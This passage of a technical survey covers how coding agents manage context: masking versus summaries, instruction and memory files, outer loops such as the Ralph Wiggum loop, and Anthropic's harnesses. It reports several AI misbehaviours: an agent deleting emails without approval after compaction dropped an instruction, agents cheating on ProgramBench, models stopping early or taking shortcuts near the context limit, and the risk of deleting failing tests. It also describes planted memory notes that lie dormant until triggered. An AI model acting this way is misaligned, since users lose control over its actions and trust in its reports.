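Lindenbauer and colleagues had compared elision, which they call observation masking, with summaries a year earlier. They ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with three models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Masking kept the tool results of the last ten turns. The summary policy condensed 21 turns at a time and also kept the last ten in full. The table gives the pass rate and the cost per task:

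| Model | No trimming | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

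Masking and summarizing each roughly halved the cost in most cases. Masking was the cheapest option in four of the five, and summaries had no consistent advantage in pass rate. Each score has an uncertainty of three to four points, so most of the differences in pass rate mean little. The exception is Gemini with reasoning, which did significantly worse with either method than with no trimming.

Summaries saved less than masking, partly because the runs got longer. Qwen3-Coder took 13% more turns with summaries than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries also accounted for up to 7% of the total cost. In a trial on 50 tasks, a hybrid that masked first and summarised only after a long stretch cost 7% less than masking alone. Fan and colleagues' staged policy also applies masking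 before summarising.

Settings from one harness may not work in another. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved masking from SWE-agent to OpenHands with the same ten-turn limit, performance dropped sharply. It recovered when they kept 58 turns. They think OpenHands needs a higher limit because it leaves failed attempts in the history, where they count as turns, while SWE-agent removes some of them.

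Elision is a good default for runs of ordinary length, but over hundreds of steps with cached input, a few large cuts to the history can be cheaper than many small ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran Kimi K2.7 on graphics code for up to 400 steps. Summaries alone cost $8.10 per problem. Also clearing old tool results, in a copy of Claude Code's scheme, raised the cost to $12.84, and the sliding window cost $21.52. Each small cut invalidates the cache again, while a summary invalidates it once and leaves a much shorter history.

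### What summaries lose

Salle and colleagues used OpenCode on long tasks to test what summaries leave out. To prevent cheating, the ProgramBench task description forbids the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or basing its version on the original. In this setup, the summary replaced the whole conversation, including the task description, so a rule stayed in the context only if the model repeated it in the summary.

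Although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Once a rule was missing, nothing in the later history restored it. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The same study examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 instructions. They lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can find the finished part of a feature again by reading the code, but an instruction not to touch a file usually exists only in the conversation.

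*Slipstream* (2026) describes a real run in which the agent had finished editing `a.py` and was supposed to leave `b.py` untouched, but compaction lost that instruction. In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until instructed. The agent obeyed at first. The compaction summary then described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

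*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can completely rule out losing information that later steps need. A summary leaves information out, so two different histories can lead to the same one. Suppose that in one session the user said to leave `b.py` alone, and in another the user didn't, but the two summaries are identical. The model then can't tell which session it is in. A summariser could guarantee to keep what matters only if it could predict what later steps would need.

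Benchmark scores often don't show these losses. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and found no clear effect on scores for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries made no clear difference for Opus but cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43. Saving the full history to a file before each summary didn't help any model. These results come from two runs each on only three papers.

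The lost rules don't explain the cheating on ProgramBench, which began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to include that rule in a summary.

Part of the loss comes from the harness's design. Fan and colleagues' policy never changes the task description, so the three ProgramBench rules would have stayed in the context, but this doesn't help with instructions the user gives later. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the system prompt and the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. It also rereads up to five files the agent has worked with, though for files over 5,000 tokens it restores only the path. An instruction the user typed into the conversation survives only if the summary includes it, so a rule that must last the whole session is safer in the instruction file.

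## Memory files: instructions and notes stored on disk

A memory file is a file on disk that the agent reads in later runs. The project instruction file that Claude Code reloads after compaction is one example. Other memory files contain the agent's own notes, plans, or procedures for particular jobs.

| Type | Usual author | When the text enters the context | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | People | At the start of every session | Test commands, coding conventions, folders to leave alone |
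| The agent's notes, such as MEMORY.md | The agent | An index at the start, details when the model opens them | Findings from debugging, the user's preferences |
| Plan or to-do list | The agent or a person | When the model opens it or the harness sends it | Remaining work, the current hypothesis |
| Skill, in a file called SKILL.md | People | When the user or the model calls for it | Steps for a recurring job, such as publishing a release |

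### Instruction files

CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's own format, while AGENTS.md is an open format for coding agents. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), the Copilot agent reads both, as well as GEMINI.md.

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) looked for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files in 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. At least one of the two was present in 26.3% of the repositories, and in 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. About half of the statements in a typical repository's files are rules, and the rest describe the project or point to commands and documents. The most common specific subject is checking the work before declaring it finished, and half of the repositories with these files have a rule about it. Three quarters of the instructions don't include a reason.

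The agent can also write the first version of the file itself, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes. Claude Code does this with the `/init` command. Zarzycki found wording or headings typical of such a command's output in 15.8% of cases. The true share is probably higher, because some tools leave no recognisable trace.

### Notes, plans and skills

Claude Code keeps its own notes in a feature called auto memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a folder for each project on the user's machine, with an index called `MEMORY.md` and more detailed files such as `debugging.md`. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens the other files as needed. It also decides what is worth saving, so some sessions leave no notes.

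The agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which ran for 30 hours each, had one file for techniques they had learned and another for events. At the start of each session, the harness added the whole techniques file to the system prompt, but only the time and a summary of each event.

A plan counts as a memory file only if it is saved on disk, where a later run can read it. Agents that restart with an empty history depend on these files.

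A skill contains instructions for one kind of job. At first the model receives only the skill's name and a short description, and the harness adds the full text when the user invokes the skill or the model judges it relevant. If a project keeps a 2,000-word release procedure (about 2,700 tokens) in CLAUDE.md, every call in every session includes it, whereas a skill with the same text enters the context only when somebody wants a release. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* recommends the same division for Codex, with AGENTS.md always loaded and SKILL.md used for particular tasks.

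Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, found that Codex looks for skills in `.agents/skills` and Claude Code in `.claude/skills`, and linked the folders so both could share one copy. Skills are still fairly rare. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study that found skills and subagents in fewer than 20% of the repositories it examined. Many of the repositories in that study had only an instruction file.

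### Where Claude Code and Codex look

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and Anthropic's documentation describe similar searches for instruction files:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Personal file | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` |
| Project files | Every CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md in the current folder and the folders above it | At most one file per folder, from the project's root down to the current folder |
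| Folders below the current one | Loads their files when the model works there | Doesn't search them |
| Order in the context | Personal file first, then from the outermost folder inwards | The same |
| Size limit | None, but Anthropic advises under 200 lines per file | 32 KiB in total, unless the user changes it |

An organisation can also install a CLAUDE.md for everyone on a machine, and Claude Code loads it before the personal file. Both harnesses put the combined text into a user message near the start of the history, so the model receives it again with every call.

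Codex adds files starting at the root and stops when it reaches the size limit, so it presumably leaves out the files nearest the current folder, which are also the most specific.

Claude Code offers two ways to split a long file. A line such as `@docs/testing.md` imports another file, but the harness loads the import immediately, so this saves no tokens. A rule in `.claude/rules/` can apply only to certain paths, such as `src/api/**/*.ts`, and the harness then loads it only when the model opens a matching file.

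Since version 2.1.277 (September 2026), Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md. By default, it does so only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the current folder or above it. Anthropic warns that a CLAUDE.local.md has the same effect as a CLAUDE.md, so a programmer who adds one for private notes stops Claude Code from reading the team's AGENTS.md unless they change a setting.

### The cost of a sample file

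An AGENTS.md for the project with the `average` function might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md
- Run the tests with `pytest tests/unit`. The full suite takes over 20 minutes.
- Functions in `stats.py` return 0 for an empty list.
- Use `logging`, not `print`, for progress messages.
- Don't edit `legacy/`. The billing system imports it.
```

This is about 250 characters, or 63 tokens at four characters per token. The table gives its cost at Claude Opus 5.5 prices over a run of 104 calls, the Claude Code average in Liu and Han's experiment. It also gives the cost for a file of 818 words, the median in Zarzycki's census, and for one that just fits within Codex's limit.

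| File | Tokens per call | Tokens over 104 calls | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample file | 63 | 6,600 | $0.03 | $0.002 |
| Median file | 1,090 | 113,000 | $0.45 | $0.03 |
| 32 KiB file | 8,190 | 852,000 | $3.41 | $0.21 |

With Claude Fable 5.2, the median file would cost $0.91 without caching, because uncached input costs twice as much, at $8 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads on both models, so caching removes most of the difference. Even a long instruction file costs little if the cache works, although it still takes up space in the context window.

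### Weights, history and disk

"Memory" can refer to three different things in a coding agent. One is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which don't change when the agent runs. The weights let a model use pytest without a note explaining how, but they don't include the fact that one company's full test suite takes 20 minutes.

The history records the current run. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype whose "memory" is a list of tool calls and results in the computer's main memory. The list disappears when the program exits, so the next run starts empty.

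A file on disk remains after a run ends, but it affects the model only if something puts its text into the context. Szypowicz showed this using a folder that contained only an AGENTS.md file, which gave the "canary word" as PERIWINKLE. He asked Claude Code for the word and told it not to read any files. With telemetry (the reporting of usage data to Anthropic) turned off, Claude Code never loaded AGENTS.md and showed no warning. After he added a CLAUDE.md that imported the file, the model gave the right word. Anthropic's documentation lists this loading failure only for versions before 2.1.281.

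A note can also go unread because the model never looks for it. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) had Claude Code add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source Java project. In one run, the agent had a memory store containing four useful notes, with tools and instructions for reading them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. In three other runs, a program inserted notes automatically, for example when the agent first opened the file that a note was about, and the agent received them every time. One run is weak evidence, but Fan and colleagues' models also rarely used their recall tool. All 12 runs in Saha's experiment passed the tests, including those without notes.

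Saha also compared keeping facts in the conversation history with storing them on disk over many compactions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received ten made-up facts once, in a file that was then deleted. The facts were absent from 106 of the next 108 summaries. In another run, the harness kept the same facts in a store outside the conversation and successfully inserted them after all 138 compactions.

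### Do instruction files help?

Instruction files have not measurably improved pass rates on ordinary programming tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents: Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in Qwen Code. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no instruction files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories that have them. Each agent attempted all the tasks without an instruction file and with one it had generated itself. It also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

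Generated files lowered the pass rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these differences could easily be due to chance, but the gap between generated and developers' files on the new tasks was statistically significant (*p* = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

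Most of the extra cost came from changes in what the agents did. On the new tasks, the developers' files raised Claude Code's average cost from $1.15 to $1.30. The files averaged 641 words, which would cost about one cent over a 45-step run at the cache prices above. With a file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and often reasoned more. They did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise.

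Many instruction files include an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help the agents find the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and the instruction files didn't meaningfully reduce that count for any of the four agents. For GPT-5.1 mini the count rose, partly because the model searched for the instruction file and reread it although it was already in the context. The researchers recommend leaving out generated instruction files and limiting human-written ones to requirements that aren't in the README.

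The files may still be useful despite these results. The tests check whether the code works, so an agent's score wouldn't improve if it used `logging` instead of `print`, and such conventions make up much of what people put in instruction files. All the tasks were also in Python, which models already know well.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also compared an AGENTS.md that was always in the context with a wiki that the agent could read when it wanted. The experiment had 288 runs, on 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex:

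| | No file | AGENTS.md in every call | Wiki on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time, so the results in the table don't rule out a useful effect. The failed attempts are more informative. In solutions that failed only a few tests, Khatri found mistakes in design and logic, not missing facts that an instruction file could have supplied. In one case, the code should have renewed an authentication token before it expired, but instead retried after a failure.

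One repository's AGENTS.md, which contained a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with AGENTS.md in the context and 1.67 times with the wiki. The average attempt took 45 minutes without the file and 34 with it. These figures come from five tasks at most, and Codex was no faster with the file. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output for Codex.

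A note clearly helps when the agent can't get the information from the code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) used a repository with two equivalent authentication modules, only one of which the team had approved. Nothing in the code indicated which. Without a note, the agents called the choice a tie, guessed, and picked the wrong module in all five trials with each model. With the decision in memory, they always picked the right one. A frontier model did no better than the much smaller Claude Haiku, because neither could infer the team's decision from the code.

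### Recording the state of a project

An instruction file contains what somebody knew before the task began. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, had the agent also record what it learned during the task. They added four kinds of record to Claude Code:

- The *task state* contains the current problem and the agent's hypothesis about it.
- The *event log* lists findings, edits, test results and decisions, with reasons.
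- *Relation notes* list the callers, tests and documents that a change may affect.
- *Procedure guidance* lists approaches that have repeatedly failed.

The harness copies the current problem, the latest events and a few other items from these records into a short working brief for the model. It builds the brief by fixed rules, without asking a model for a summary. Before the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a source file, the harness searches the project for code that may depend on it. If the agent seems stuck, for instance because it keeps rereading one file, a separate model session looks through the full log and can add a suggestion to the brief.

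Zou and colleagues compared this system with plain Claude Code on two benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both systems. The first, RefactorBench, tests whether an agent can reorganise code and keep the rest of the project consistent. The researchers arranged its tasks into chains. The second, ChainSWE, has a series of related bugs in one project.

| | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench, complete chains | 29.4% | 35.3% |
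| RefactorBench, single tasks | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| RefactorBench, checks on imports, calls and documentation | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| ChainSWE, bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE, tests that passed before and now fail | 16 | 23 |
| ChainSWE, average time | 300 s | 383 s |

The gains in completed work are small in absolute terms. The RefactorBench percentages match 5 and 6 complete chains out of 17, so the difference may be a single chain. On ChainSWE, the percentages correspond to about five more fixes among 114 bugs, along with seven more broken tests. The clearest improvement is in the follow-up work on RefactorBench, where one would expect notes about related files to help. StateHarness passed 94.4% of the checks on imports, up from 82.7%, and all of those on documentation, up from 90.9%, but its pass rate on function calls stayed at 93.3%.

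The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because StateHarness also adds searches, reminders and an instruction to check everything before stopping. In one ChainSWE task, both systems made the same overly broad fix to sqlglot, a program for translating database queries. Claude Code ran only the tests for the reported bug and left ten other tests failing. The agent using StateHarness had a record that related tests had passed earlier and an instruction to rerun them. It found the failures and narrowed the fix.

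However, the agent doesn't always act on what it records. In a data compression task, it noted that its results had missed their targets and that more tuning might be necessary, then stopped.

### Stale files

Memory files can become outdated as a project changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a check of 356 public repositories, which found that 23% had instruction files mentioning code that no longer existed. Even the AGENTS.md in OpenAI's Codex repository included, for 24 days, an instruction for agents to update a deleted document.

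Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the conventions in the instruction file conflicted with those in the code. In one, the file required `print` for messages while all the existing code used `logging`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

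Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, with a sentence added by Claude Code telling the model to follow it exactly, while the code arrives as a tool result. Models are trained to give tool results less authority so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The same training also gives an outdated line in AGENTS.md more authority than the code it describes.

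To fix this, they added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report the conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and all 160 runs passed the tests. But in all 40 projects the documentation was out of date and the code was right. If a team moving from `print` to `logging` writes the new rule while most of the code still uses `print`, the added sentence would make the agent keep using `print`.

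Some systems try to detect stale notes automatically. *EA-Graph* (2026) stores each note with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file that the agent checked the note against. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the system marks the note as stale. Saha's program adds a warning to a note whose file has changed. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command checks instruction files for references to missing files and for rules that contradict each other.

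### Contradictory instructions

Because a harness combines several files, the model may receive conflicting rules. Some projects forbid crediting an AI tool in commit messages, the short descriptions that accompany changes, while others require it. Zarzycki found a ban in 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages, and a requirement in only 59 repositories. If a programmer's personal file requires the credit and the project's file forbids it, the context contains both rules, and Claude may follow either one, according to Anthropic.

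OpenAI's documentation says that files closer to the current folder override earlier ones because they come later in the text. The model still receives both of any two conflicting rules, so the override works only if the model follows the later one. An AGENTS.override.md file is more reliable, because Codex reads it instead of the AGENTS.md in the same folder and the model never receives the replaced text.

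The model may fail to follow even a clear rule in a memory file. The last line of the sample file is an instruction not to edit `legacy/`. If an edit there could break the billing system, a permission rule is safer, because the harness can block the tool call even if the model attempts it.

### False and planted notes

A note can be wrong when it is written, and later runs may still trust it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two programs that extract notes from conversations. In one example, Alice became an administrator and lost the role the same day. Both programs recorded the loss when it came up in the session. When it didn't, both recorded her as an administrator who was handling software releases, and the agent later acted on that.

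An attacker could also plant a note. Saha cites research in which planted notes stayed inactive until a later situation triggered them, and simple filters didn't stop them. Saving malicious text to memory may also give it more authority. When the agent reads the text on a web page, the model receives it as a tool result. If the agent copies it into its notes and the harness adds those notes to the system prompt, as in *Is this machine playing?*, the model receives it as an instruction in the next session.

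Saha's program labels inserted notes as written by an AI session and not endorsed by any person, and tells the model to verify them. Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working folder, because somebody else may have added the import. This approval doesn't cover the text of CLAUDE.md itself.

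## Restarting the model with a fresh context

Compaction keeps one run going. The alternative is to let the run end and start a new one with an empty history, carrying over only the files on disk. A program that does this repeatedly is an outer loop.

### The outer loop

Let *F* be the state of the files and *p* a fixed prompt. Each iteration of the outer loop computes

*F′* = Run(*p*, *F*)

where Run is one complete inner loop, from the first model call to the reply that contains no tool call. The next iteration computes Run(*p*, *F′*), and so on. *F* includes everything the agent can read from disk, such as the source code, the memory files and the record of past changes kept by git, the version-control program. In outline:

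```
repeat:
    history = [the prompt]
    run the inner loop until it stops
    discard history
```

The equation doesn't include the history. If the agent spends 40 steps finding out that a test fails only on Windows and doesn't write this down, the next run has to find it out again. If the agent writes down something false, the error stays in *F* until a later run corrects it, and that run can't see how the earlier run reached its conclusion.

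The same *p* and *F* can lead to a different *F′*, because the model's output is partly random. This matters most when a run leaves the files unchanged, because the next run then starts from the same position, and only chance or a change outside the files can make it turn out differently. A note about the failed attempt changes *F*, even if the code stays the same. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends recording what failed and why, because later sessions will otherwise try the same dead ends. In the project it describes, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. One useful note recorded that a numerical method didn't work for the equations and which method replaced it.

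Several other kinds of repetition look similar from outside. They differ in what happens to the history and the files:

| Event | History | Files |
|---|---|---|
| The inner loop takes another step | Continues | Stay as they are |
| The harness compacts the history | Continues from a summary | Stay as they are |
| The outer loop starts another iteration | Starts empty | Stay as they are |
| A program retries the task | Starts empty | Return to their original state |

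Retrying a task five times produces five separate attempts, and a person or program has to choose one. A mistake in one attempt can't affect the next. An outer loop instead builds a single result over its five iterations, so mistakes carry over into later iterations along with the progress.

One clear advantage of an outer loop over compaction is that the model receives the complete prompt every time. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, repeated summaries gradually lost the task's rules. An outer loop preserves the rules in *p* because it reads them from a file at every start. But an instruction that the user types during a run is lost at the next restart unless somebody saves it.

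Restarting also limits the quadratic growth in input. For example, if a task takes 400 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, and Claude Code's preamble is 16,600 tokens, a single run without trimming would read 86 million tokens, while eight runs of 50 steps would read 16 million. Each new run needs some steps to find out where the project stands. Ten extra steps per run would raise the total to 22 million tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's cache prices, that input would cost about $7, compared with $19 for the single run. Compaction would provide some of the same savings.

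### The Ralph Wiggum loop

The best-known outer loop is one line of shell script by the programmer Geoffrey Huntley. Huntley, in the podcast episode *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, dates the idea to February 2025. "Ralph" is slang for vomiting, which is how he felt when he saw what the technique could mean for programmers' jobs. It is also the name of a boy in *The Simpsons*, and Huntley thought the loop was likewise rather dumb, lovable and unwilling to give up. He published it in July 2025. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, quotes the command:

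```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
```

`while :` repeats the rest of the line forever. `cat PROMPT.md` outputs the prompt file, and the vertical bar passes that text to Amp, a coding agent. When Amp finishes, the shell starts it again with the same text. The command doesn't check whether the work is complete, so a person has to interrupt it.

Repeating the same prompt can produce progress because the prompt contains a procedure, and the agent gets the particular task from files. *The Ralph Wiggum Loop from First Principles*, a set of notes on Huntley's explanation, describes a procedure in which the agent studies the specifications, finds the plan, picks the most important task, completes it, updates the plan and commits the change to git. Suppose the plan for a compiler lists a parser and a type checker. In the first run, the agent builds the parser and marks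 it as done. In the second run, it receives the same prompt but moves on to the type checker because the plan now lists the parser as done.

Huntley limits each run to one task because, in his experience, a model with too many goals may drop one. Every run has to load the specifications again, so he calls the method "incredibly inefficient". Even so, he puts the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in such a loop at $10.42 an hour, or about $250 for a full day. That doesn't include the time of the person who writes the specifications and checks the results.

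Huntley's showpiece is a programming language called cursed. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, he says he asked for a language like Go with its keywords replaced by Gen Z slang, so `slay` defines a function and `damn` returns a value. Huntley had never written a compiler. After three months, the loop had produced one that could compile programs for macOS, Linux and Windows, along with half-finished extensions for three code editors and an incomplete standard library. According to Dex, the loop built the language three times, in C, Rust and Zig.

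The loop did produce cursed, but the result is inconsistent. Huntley's sample program contains `struct` and `null`, although his keyword list replaces them with `squad` and `nah`. He expects that more loops could fix cursed's problems, but only if people who know compilers steer them through the prompts.

Dex's experiments show how much a loop's results depend on the files it starts with. He wrote half a page about a personal productivity program, then had one loop turn it into specifications and a second build the program. He read the specifications only after seeing the disappointing result, and found they were badly wrong. The second loop had no other description of what he wanted, so it couldn't detect the error.

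In a better-prepared attempt, Dex spent about an hour on a document of coding standards, half of that time with an engineer who knew the project. He then started a loop with a prompt to make the code match the standards. The agent wrote its own plan and worked through it in six hours, and his team mostly liked the result. But other people had changed the code in the meantime, and the team never merged the loop's version. Dex concluded that running the loop again on the current code is easier than reconciling the two versions.

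Loops can also run for too long, which Huntley calls "overbaking". In one case, this produced support for post-quantum cryptography that nobody had requested. If the model is always prompted to choose the next most important task, it will choose one even when nothing important remains.

### Anthropic's two-prompt harness

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post by Justin Young, describes a more structured outer loop. Anthropic had found that even Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, couldn't build a production-quality web application from a short request, such as one to build a clone of claude.ai.

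The runs failed in two ways. Early on, the agent tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what the undocumented code was for, and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that a lot already worked and declare the job finished, because the source code didn't show what was still missing.

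Anthropic's solution uses one prompt for the first session and another for all the rest:

*F*₁ = Run(*p*_init, *F*₀), and then *F*ₖ₊₁ = Run(*p*_code, *F*ₖ)

The first session, called the initializer, sets up the project without building any features. It expands the user's request into a list of features, all marked as failing. The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 entries. The initializer also writes a setup script called `init.sh` and a progress log called `claude-progress.txt`, and makes the first git commit.

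Every later session starts by working out where the project stands. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for programmers, suggests telling the model exactly how to do this. A session might go as follows:

1. The agent checks which folder it is in and reads the progress notes, the feature list and the git log.
2. It starts the application with the setup script and tests a basic function, in case the previous session broke something.
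3. It picks one failing feature and builds it.
4. It tests the feature, for instance by operating the application in a browser.
5. It marks the feature as passing, commits the code and updates the notes.

Each entry in the feature list has a category, a description, test steps and a field called `passes`. This invented entry uses the same format:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "User can rename a conversation",
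  "steps": [
    "Open the menu next to a conversation",
    "Choose 'Rename' and enter a new title",
    "Reload the page and check the title"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

After a successful session, the last field is `"passes": true` and the rest of the entry is unchanged. The other files might change like this, again with invented contents:

| | Before the session | After the session |
|---|---|---|
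| Feature list | 61 of 200 passing | 62 of 200 passing |
| Progress log | "Next: renaming conversations" | "Renaming works. Very long titles overflow the sidebar. Next: deleting conversations" |
| Latest git commit | "Add conversation search" | "Add conversation renaming" |

The guide recommends a structured format such as JSON for test results and ordinary text for progress notes. It also recommends telling the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Otherwise, an agent could make the test suite pass by deleting the tests that fail.

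Anthropic wants each session to end in what it calls a clean state, with orderly, documented code and no major bugs, so that a developer could start on the next feature straight away. This matters more in an outer loop than in one long run. In a long run, an agent that stops halfway through an edit can normally continue because the history contains its reasons for the edit, but after a restart only the half-edited file remains.

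The method is slow. According to *autonomous coding*, a package based on Anthropic's demonstration, a coding session usually takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

The feature list addresses both original failures, since it gives each session a small job and shows how much remains. But later sessions rely on the list, so they have little reason to build a feature the initializer left out, and they will probably skip a broken one that an earlier session marked as passing. In a 2026 post about a newer harness, Anthropic acknowledged that applications from its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when people tried to use them. The newer harness has a separate evaluator to look for them.

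### Context anxiety

Anthropic also restarted its agents because some models begin to wrap up their work when they estimate that they are near the context limit, even if much of the task remains. Anthropic calls this behaviour "context anxiety".

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was the clearest case. Cognition noticed the behaviour when it rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for the model. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) summarises Cognition's report that the model tracked the length of its context, summarised aggressively near the end and wrote its observations to files without being told to. *The model that learned to worry* (fischerafael) reports that Sonnet 4.5 also took shortcuts near the supposed limit, and that its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Cognition's fix included turning on a one-million-token context window,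 presumably because this made the limit seem far away.

Sonnet 4.5 still tended to stop early after compaction, so Anthropic used context resets instead. Each new agent started far from its context limit, with a written handoff that described the state of the work and the next steps. The handoff had to contain everything the next agent needed, and the resets made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and lengthened waits.

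The early stopping largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. Anthropic dropped the resets from its newer harness and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. In its post on Managed Agents, Anthropic calls the resets "dead weight" for Opus 4.5. The company's account of its own engineering gives no scores for either model with and without resets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

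Before the two-prompt harness, Opus 4.5 had failed on long projects even with compaction, but it had only a short request to work from. Anthropic's newer harness removed the restarts but still gave the model a detailed written plan and one feature at a time, which suggests that the plan was the more lasting part of the design.

Anthropic's current guide still suggests that programmers consider starting a new context window instead of using compaction, because the company's latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from files. The guide also warns that Claude may still try to finish early as it nears the context limit. It recommends telling the model in the prompt that the harness will compact the context automatically, so it shouldn't stop early to save tokens.

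Whether to restart or compact therefore depends on where the important information is stored. Restarting makes sense for a project with good tests, a current plan and regular commits, because a new run can recover nearly everything from disk. Compaction is safer when much of the information exists only in a conversation with the user, although a summary can lose some of that too.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

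The largest outer loop that Anthropic has described in detail produced a C compiler. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks without internet access. They had to write the compiler from scratch in Rust, and it had to be able to compile the Linux kernel.

Each agent ran in a loop much like Huntley's, with a prompt to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work and choose what to do next. The script turned off Claude Code's permission checks because nobody was there to approve tool calls. Carlini advises running it only in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. The loop had no exit condition, but one agent accidentally ended it by running a command that killed every shell process, including the one running the loop.

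The agents had no managing agent and communicated only through files in a shared git repository. Each worked on its own copy of the project and regularly exchanged changes with the repository. To claim a task, an agent added a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing a task, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded its own and removed the claim. The loop then started a new session in a fresh container.

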